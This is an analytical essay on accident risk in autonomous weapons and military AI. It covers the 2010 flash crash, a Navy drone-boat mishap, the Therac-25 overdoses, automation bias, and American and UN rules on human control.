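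The 9 percent rule was less cautious than it looks. A seller with a small share of a busy market should not move the price much, but part of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and avoid holding much for long. They bought contracts from the fund and passed them to one another. According to the official report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

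The selling program could not distinguish this activity from real demand. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in the previous minute, it would have tried to sell about 900 in the next. If traders passing the same contracts back and forth had raised that figure to 50,000, it would have tried to sell 4,500, even though no more people wanted to own the contracts. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day.

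At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to act when a chain of waiting orders threatened to push the price too far at once. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market then reopened with an auction. Prices steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By 3:08 the E-mini was back to nearly its earlier price.

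CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to supply the missing orders and led to the recovery. The company had an interest in crediting the pause, but slides from the SEC (2010), the American securities regulator, also show the rebound starting with it. The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, although low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. The pause covered only one market, so it did not protect everyone. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 other securities at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels.

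The crash resembles Perrow's idea of a system accident in an important way, because the danger came from an interaction that was hard to see and didn't require anything to break. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders responded to falling prices much as they had on the previous three days.

Still, much of the crash has a simpler explanation. Somebody chose to sell $4.1 billion of contracts with no limit on price. Kirilenko and colleagues cite economic theory that a large, sudden sale can crash a market without any bad news, because the traders who buy from sellers and resell to buyers can hold only a limited amount. In the four days they studied, these traders never held more than a net 6,000 contracts, a small fraction of the 75,000 for sale. Such a crash doesn't require computers, though Scharre notes that they made this one faster by completing in 20 minutes a sale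 that would normally have taken several hours. Some of the disturbance may also have been deliberate, since American prosecutors charged a London trader in 2015 with manipulating the market by computer.

Scharre fears a "flash war", in which opposing weapons react to each other faster than anyone can intervene. In the 2010 flash crash, all the E-mini programs traded through one exchange, which could stop them together, and exchanges could cancel some of the worst trades afterwards. Countries at war have no shared authority that can pause their weapons, and nobody can undo a missile strike. But weapons usually take time to reach their targets, which gives two ships a hundred miles apart some slack that two trading programs lack. The comparison is therefore closest for attacks on computer networks and for forces already within range of each other.

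The pause was also automatic. No official could have diagnosed the problem and agreed on a response in five seconds. A machine can therefore add slack as well as remove it, if someone has decided in advance when everything should stop.

### The drone boat and the tug

The US Navy had a much smaller problem with autonomous software on 23 June 2025, during a test off California. An uncrewed boat suddenly accelerated while under tow, capsizing the tugboat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers picked him up, and he declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that the Navy ended the test early.

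The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* says the boat had reportedly received an inadvertent command. In a Reuters report in TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, a person with direct knowledge of the test blamed a combination of human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and autonomous software from outside. The source gave the same explanation for a second accident some weeks later, when one drone boat stalled and another hit it and vaulted over its deck.

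*The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled*, an Isegoria blog post that quotes another writer, gives a more detailed account. In this version, the autonomous software was supposed to stay off until the boats were well out to sea, but it somehow came on during the tow. One of its rules was to keep 80 metres away from every other object, so the boat tried to move away from the tug while still tied to it. The captain had no way to take control.

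If this account is right, a rule for avoiding collisions combined with a towrope to cause an accident that neither would have caused alone, which is the kind of interaction Perrow described. But anyone who had thought about towing a boat with that rule switched on could have predicted the result, and keeping the software off was meant to prevent such trouble. The Navy has not published a full explanation, so the accident can't be classified with much confidence.

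Reuters reported that the Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomous software. L3Harris said it stood behind its product. The Navy still wants boats that can move in swarms without human command.

The June 2025 test had little potential for damage because it involved a single boat on a rope. In July 2026 Navy specialists drove a boat of apparently the same type, carrying an explosive warhead, into an old warship. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) reports that it worked as designed and left a substantial hole. An unwanted command to an armed boat could do much more harm than the one that capsized the tug, even if such a command were no more likely.

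### The case for letting machines decide

Supporters of delegation can accept nearly everything above and still have a good case, partly because people make terrible mistakes too. The crew of the Vincennes killed 290 people even though their computer had the aircraft's correct altitude. Soldiers also commit atrocities on purpose, which a machine would do only if somebody told it to. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Scharre cites, has argued for reasons like these that robots could reduce civilian casualties.

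People can also cause an accident by taking over. In June 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The aircraft was flying normally, and within 11 seconds the pilots had worked out that they had lost their speed readings. They then made a series of errors that stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre thinks confusing automation was partly to blame, but the case is still evidence against relying on a person to step in when a machine fails.

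Critics of autonomous weapons therefore have to compare them with real soldiers, who get tired and frightened. But handing decisions to AI doesn't remove human error. People still write the software, choose the mission and decide when to switch the weapon on. A mistake in the software can also affect every weapon that uses it, whereas the pilots of flight 447 crashed a single aircraft.

Speed is a better argument for delegation. Suppose a ship detects a missile 20 kilometres away, approaching at 900 metres a second. The crew has about 22 seconds to respond. If ten missiles arrive together, the crew has about two seconds for each, which is too little time for anyone to check and approve every shot. According to Scharre, at least 30 countries already have defences that can fire by themselves while a person watches.

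He does not object to these defences in principle. He points out that they protect ships, bases and vehicles with people in them, that they fire at objects and vehicles, and that somebody nearby can physically switch them off. The same reasoning does not justify an autonomous weapon that targets people on foot, who move slowly enough for an operator to approve each attack. Even some fast defences require human approval. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells, automatically avoids friendly aircraft, but an operator must still confirm each target.

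Scharre and Maas both warn that the need for speed can reinforce itself, with each side automating because the other has. They are right, but this is little help to a country whose enemy has already automated, because slowing its own defences would not slow the attack. An agreement might help if each side could check that the other was keeping it.

Supporters also point out that an enemy can jam the radio link to a drone, which leaves a drone that has to wait for approval useless or defenceless. A weapon with no link might also be harder to hack. Scharre replies that harmful software can still get in during maintenance, and that without a link nobody can recall a drone that has gone wrong. He thinks crews in nearby vehicles could often approve targets over short-range links that resist jamming. This is plausible, but it puts those crews closer to the enemy, and he doesn't show that the links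 would survive determined jamming.

Scharre concedes that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, and this is the hardest point for his argument. Suppose that a drone with an operator attacks a wrong target on 1 mission in 1,000, and that the operator always stops it after the first mistake. An autonomous drone fails on only 1 mission in 10,000, but then fires all six of its missiles at wrong targets. Over 10,000 missions, the autonomous drone hits about six wrong targets and the drone with an operator about ten, so the autonomous drone does less damage overall even though each of its failures is worse.

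Shared faults would not change that average. If 50 autonomous drones failed together, they could hit 300 wrong targets in a day, but such days would be correspondingly rare. A commander could still prefer drones with operators if one disaster on that scale might lose a war or start a wider one. Otherwise, choosing drones with operators would mean accepting more deaths on average to avoid a small chance of a great many at once.

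It would be hard to establish that the autonomous drone goes wrong on only 1 mission in 10,000, because this would take about 30,000 missions without a failure, in conditions like those of the war. An armed force could collect that much evidence for frequent tasks in which each error does limited harm, and if the machine did better than people, the case for using it would be strong. But decisions with enormous consequences, such as how to respond to a nuclear warning, are so rare that nobody will ever have enough cases.

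Scharre expects teams of people and machines to do better than either alone, and uses chess as his example. But he admits in a footnote that in very fast games the person adds nothing and may introduce errors, and that the same may become true of slower games as computers improve. Supporters of delegation can reasonably expect the same in some military tasks. The comparison is limited because chess has fixed rules and nobody can deceive a player about where the pieces are. Scharre thinks people are most valuable in situations the designers did not plan for.

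Armed forces can also run dangerous machines safely when they try hard enough. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. In 1963 it began SUBSAFE, a strict programme covering design, materials, construction and testing. Over the next 40 years it lost one submarine, which had not been certified under the programme, compared with about 13 expected at the old rate. Scharre accepts that this is impressive but doubts that many armed forces could apply the same discipline to every autonomous weapon. SUBSAFE also dealt with a settled technology, while AI changes much faster.

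Finally, normal accident theory gives no failure rates for autonomous weapons or human crews. A defence minister can't use it to work out whether an autonomous weapon will go wrong on 1 mission in 100 or 1 in 10 million, or whether a human crew would do better. Scharre has no real answer to this. He sensibly advises officials to distrust any estimate, but the same distrust applies to his own side's belief that people would be safer.

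The damage a weapon could do is easier to estimate than its chance of failure. Planners can count its missiles, measure its range, and work out how many copies would be in use and how long it would take to stop them. When they don't know which of two weapons will fail more often, they can at least compare how much damage each could do if it failed. That is a good reason to keep people in control of weapons that could do great harm before anyone could stop them, but a much weaker reason to object to a gun that can only shoot down incoming shells.

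## Limits on what AI may decide in war

Planners who can estimate how much damage a weapon could do, but not how often it will fail, still have to choose a precaution. Most proposals would give people more time, simplify the system, limit the harm from any one failure, or keep machines away from the task.

| Remedy | Failures it would stop | Failures it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, automatic pause or human approval | Those that become obvious in the extra time | Those that still look normal when the time is up | An enemy can use the delay |
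| Simpler system | Hidden interactions between parts | A broken part, or false information from outside | Lost functions |
| Limits on area, time and ammunition | Repeated attacks on wrong targets, whatever the cause | The first wrong attack | The weapon may stop when it is needed |
| No AI for the task | Any failure of AI in that task | Human mistakes | Less protection from attacks too fast for people |

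### What a pause costs

Extra time helps only if it brings new information. A short wait would probably have saved the Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The operators at Three Mile Island had about 100 minutes, but their instruments kept giving misleading readings.

A delay matters more when an attack leaves less time to respond. A five-second pause would use up nearly a quarter of the 22 seconds that the ship's crew had in the earlier example, and let the missile come 4.5 kilometres closer. The same pause would make almost no difference with a ballistic missile half an hour away.

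An automatic pause also needs a trigger, and a sensitive trigger will stop the weapon needlessly. After the 2010 crash, American regulators extended the use of automatic trading halts. Scharre reports that a handful now occur on an ordinary day, and that more than 1,000 occurred on one day in August 2015. A stock exchange can tolerate frequent halts because each one stops every trader in that share, but a weapon's pause stops only that weapon. An enemy who discovered the trigger would set it off just before attacking. Pauses therefore suit a drone searching for targets better than a gun protecting a ship, because a paused drone loses an opportunity, while a paused gun may leave the ship to be hit.

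Slow approval is also a risk before the fighting starts. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026 from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about getting anti-drone systems to the troops faster. Under the order, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Legal reviews of such weapons should take no more than ten days, and the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a significant change creates new risk. These rules are reasonable for a base that has no defence against drones. But when every service relies on one review, a fault that the reviewers miss will reach all of them.

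### Leveson's plan for nuclear systems

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, wants armed forces to simplify their nuclear systems. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she credits three principles with preventing accidental nuclear explosions: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Isolation means that barriers keep stray electricity away from the parts that set off the weapon. Incompatibility means that the arming signal has a pattern that lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. Inoperability means that in a fire or crash, some essential part stops working before the barriers give way.

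NORAD broke the second principle in 1980 by testing its lines with messages in the format of a real attack warning.

Leveson would remove every unnecessary function from nuclear command systems. She would prefer hardware to software wherever engineers can be surer of the hardware, and physically separate critical systems from other networks. She would also exclude AI completely, because nobody can show that it is trustworthy enough.

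Simplifying a system mainly prevents accidents in which nothing breaks. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its legs produced a brief, expected signal when they unfolded. The software treated this as a landing and shut down the engines, and the craft crashed. In another case, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile, as the test plan required. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software substituted a better-placed missile, which was live. This could not have happened without automatic substitution, though pilots would sometimes have had to pick another missile themselves.

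Removing parts from a system can cut the number of dangerous pairs by a larger proportion than the number of parts. In the earlier example, a system of 1,000 parts had about 50 dangerous pairs. With half as many parts and the same share of dangerous pairs, it would have about 12.

Engineers can go too far in removing equipment that seems unnecessary. The separate lines from the sensors to the command posts, which showed that the attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false, duplicated information that NORAD was already sending. Someone looking for unnecessary equipment in 1978 might well have removed them. Leveson gives most of the credit for avoiding disaster to conservative engineering, but in those two years much of it belongs to the people who compared the two sources.

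She also doubts that leaders would give up enough functions to make systems really simple. She thinks the realistic course is to cut complexity where possible and analyse what remains much more thoroughly. In the mid-2000s, analysts used her method to look for ways the American missile defence system could launch an interceptor by accident. She describes their findings using a fictional version of the system, since the real design is secret. The commands to enable and cancel firing travelled on different channels. If the enabling command was delayed, it could arrive after the cancelling one, leaving the launcher ready to fire at a target the system had since identified as friendly. The analysts also found a brief interval in which a test command could reach a live launcher.

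These findings are good evidence for her approach because nothing had yet gone wrong, but they don't show how likely an accidental launch was.

Jeffrey Ding praises developing military software in short cycles in which users try each version, while Leveson calls it "nonsensical" to claim that engineers must build something before they can know what to build. These views seem to conflict, but users can comment on a written design or a simulator without anyone altering a live system. For example, an engineer asked for a climb-or-descent indicator on Aegis years before the Vincennes put to sea.

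### Limiting the damage

Limiting the number of missiles an autonomous drone carries caps the damage it can do, even if no one knows why it fails. When the drone in the earlier example failed, it fired all six of its missiles at wrong targets. With two on board, it could have hit only two. If 50 drones shared a fault, they could hit 100 wrong targets with two missiles each, compared with 300 with six each. But the commander would need three times as many drones to carry the same number of missiles.

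Physical limits are the most dependable. A drone with two missiles cannot fire a third, and one with fuel for an hour cannot search for a day, whatever its software does. A limit on where the drone may operate is weaker, because it relies on the drone's navigation, and an enemy can jam or falsify satellite signals.

Caps on how many shots a weapon may fire without human approval work poorly for defensive weapons. A gun that needs approval to continue after ten shots may stop firing while the next missile is arriving. Caps also do little where a single mistaken attack could start a war.

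### Keeping AI out of a decision

Perrow wanted to abandon the technologies with the worst risks. Armed forces have an easier choice with AI, since they can keep it out of one decision and still use it in others.

The decision to launch nuclear weapons is the clearest case for not letting AI decide. A president has minutes rather than seconds to choose, and a country that waits can still retaliate from submarines hidden at sea. Delegating the decision would therefore add little protection while risking an enormous loss. The remaining argument for delegation is that an attack might kill everyone with authority to respond. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to solve that problem, but officers in a bunker still had to take the last step.

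Such a rule leaves an important gap, because AI can still help produce the warnings and intelligence that the leaders read. The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship in 2026 made that decision themselves, but they based it on a false report that a chatbot had helped write.

### Whether human approval works

Scharre separates three jobs that a weapon's operator may do. The operator may perform tasks the weapon needs to work, judge whether an attack is justified, and stop the attack if something goes wrong.

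He finds all three in an American air strike on Serbia on 17 April 1999. The crew of an F-15E launched a guided weapon at the reported position of a mobile radar, and the weapons officer steered it using an infrared camera in its nose. About twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording showed a church and nothing anyone could identify as a radar.

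The officer was in a good position to catch the mistake because he was already flying the weapon, and the camera gave him evidence that didn't depend on the coordinates he had been given. Someone who sees only a symbol on a screen and a request to approve an attack has much less evidence for spotting an error.

Scharre also argues that a person can stop a failure from repeating. Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, so he thinks a Patriot that nobody could halt might have shot down many more in 2003. That is plausible, but people did not contain the problem very well. Ten days after the Tornado was lost, Patriot shot down the F/A-18, partly because of a precaution commanders had introduced in between.

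Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, a government technology unit, is much more critical of approval. He argues in Military Times that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure". Like Hawley, he thinks such a person's attention and skills fade.

Dickerson's main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often halted with an obscure error message, and the operator pressed P to proceed. Dickerson says operators got used to doing this dozens or hundreds of times a day. Although the manufacturer had insisted that an overdose was impossible, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died.

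Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, mistakenly typed the code for X-rays, then corrected it to the code for an electron beam. She made the edit fast enough to trigger a software fault that left the machine set up incorrectly. It gave the patient an overdose and halted with the message "Malfunction 54", while the screen indicated that he had received too little radiation. The operator pressed P to proceed, and the machine gave him a second overdose. The camera and intercom in the treatment room weren't working that day, so she couldn't see or hear that he was hurt.

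Pressing P to proceed was a sensible habit. If a machine halts 40 times a day on 250 days a year, and one of those 10,000 halts is dangerous, an operator who always proceeds will be right 9,999 times. But when warnings are nearly always false, people learn to ignore them, including the one that matters.

The Therac-20, an earlier model, had the same software fault, but separate hardware shut off the beam before it could hurt anyone. The designers of the Therac-25 left out such hardware and relied on software. A physical limit on the dose protected patients better than an operator's confirmation did.

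Experiments show that people differ in how readily they defer to machines. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty also mattered, as did whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

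The participants were ordinary members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers, so the experiment can't show how often a trained crew would go wrong. But the pattern is worrying for an organisation that gives AI to hundreds of thousands of people after a short course. The effect of the description also fits the behaviour of the Patriot crews, whose instructors had taught them to trust the system.

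The value of having an operator approve each attack depends on how many mistakes the operator catches. Suppose a weapon proposes 1,000 attacks, ten of them on wrong targets. An attentive operator who rejects nine of those ten lets one mistaken attack through, while a bored operator who rejects only one lets nine through. Waiting for the bored operator's approval still slows the weapon down.

Commanders could measure this by planting false targets, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check. The false targets would also give operators something to find. The danger is that test data would then appear on the same display used for real weapons, which is how warning staff mistook simulated attacks for real ones in 1962 and 1979.

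Dickerson writes that in war an illusion of human oversight is worse than no oversight. This is true if designers use the operator as an excuse to leave out other safeguards, as happened with the Therac-25. Otherwise the claim is too strong, because even an inattentive operator may notice that the first missile has hit the wrong target. Armed forces therefore have good reason to keep a person who can stop a weapon, though that person's approval is not good proof that an attack is sound.

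### The American rules

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The Pentagon said it had developed the directive to prevent unintended attacks by reducing potential failures (Edwards, 2023). AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* summarises it as requiring testing and evaluation, and people who can intervene if a weapon starts to act in unintended ways.

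To limit damage, the directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or request an operator's input. The weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean much less than approval of each attack. Horowitz, a Pentagon official when the revision came out, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

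Senior officials must review and approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that officials can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. It also quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either the Pentagon had not proposed a weapon that needed the review, or it was reading the requirement narrowly.

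President Trump ordered another revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. No new version seems to have become public by December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid update could put American and allied forces at risk. He asked what would protect them if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgement.

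The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, though it requires systems to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it, which is close to what Scharre wants from an operator. It also defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from unintentional malfunctions, but the term appears only in the definitions.

Under one clause, contracts must require a company to get the government's approval before it disables or significantly changes an AI system that the forces depend on. This protects troops from losing the system in the middle of a battle, but it also means that a company that discovers a dangerous fault has to persuade officials before it can switch the system off.

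American targeting doctrine may be moving away from requiring human approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers an unpublished April 2026 revision of the doctrine. The revision describes an expected move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It says that fast warfare may require completely autonomous systems and that relying on AI alone would require clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide any. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That reply doesn't contradict the revision, because the new chapter is about the future.

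### The international rules

On 16 November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed on the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully. The statement is a political commitment with no means of verification, and it doesn't cover AI in warning systems.

The UN General Assembly went further in late 2025 with a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It expressed concern that AI could distort decisions and leave less time to make them, which might lead to accidental or unintended use of nuclear weapons. This concern is close to Perrow's worry about tight coupling. But General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, and the United States and Russia didn't support this one.

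Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

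Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In October, 163 states had supported a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument.

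| Text | Legal force | What it says about accidents |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Binds the Pentagon, which can waive the senior review | Preventing them is its stated purpose |
| US memorandum NSPM-11, 2026 | Binds US agencies | Requires testing and defines the response to malfunctions |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Political commitment | Mentions risks only in general |
| UN resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | Recommendation | Warns of accidental nuclear use |
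| Geneva decision, 2026 | Mandate to develop an instrument | Leaves the content to the experts |

The Geneva debate is largely about whether autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Those laws require forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross comes closest to Perrow's concern, because it wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons as well as those that target people. Negotiators would have to decide how to test for unpredictability, since a weapon can behave predictably in a million trials and then fail in a situation the trials didn't include.

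### Why a mutual pause is hard to arrange

No trader could gain by ignoring the five-second trading pause in 2010, because the exchange that ordered it was the only place to trade E-minis. In a battle, though, a side that keeps firing while the other has paused may win.

Each side therefore needs to be very confident that the other will stop too. Suppose that, compared with fighting on, a mutual pause would save each navy two ships on average, while a navy that paused alone would lose ten more. Pausing would then save ships on average only if the chance that the enemy also pauses is greater than 5 in 6. Few commanders would be that confident that an enemy who had just fired on them, even by accident, would pause.

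Asking the enemy may not settle whether an attack is real. Scharre points out that in 1983 the Soviet Union could have used its hotline to ask whether the United States had launched missiles. The Americans would have said no whether or not they had, so the Soviets would have learned very little from the answer.

Checking an agreement in advance is also difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but a navy could show them software with a pause built in and replace it the next day. If the navy disclosed exactly what triggers the pause, an enemy could use that information to disarm the navy's weapons.

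Rivals have done better with rules that each side can see the other following. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at one another, and a captain could see for himself whether the other ship complied. Two navies could agree to keep their autonomous boats some distance apart, and check this by radar without inspecting each other's software. The distance would give people time to intervene after a malfunction. But both navies would give up some freedom of movement, and a narrow strait that both want to control may not have enough room.
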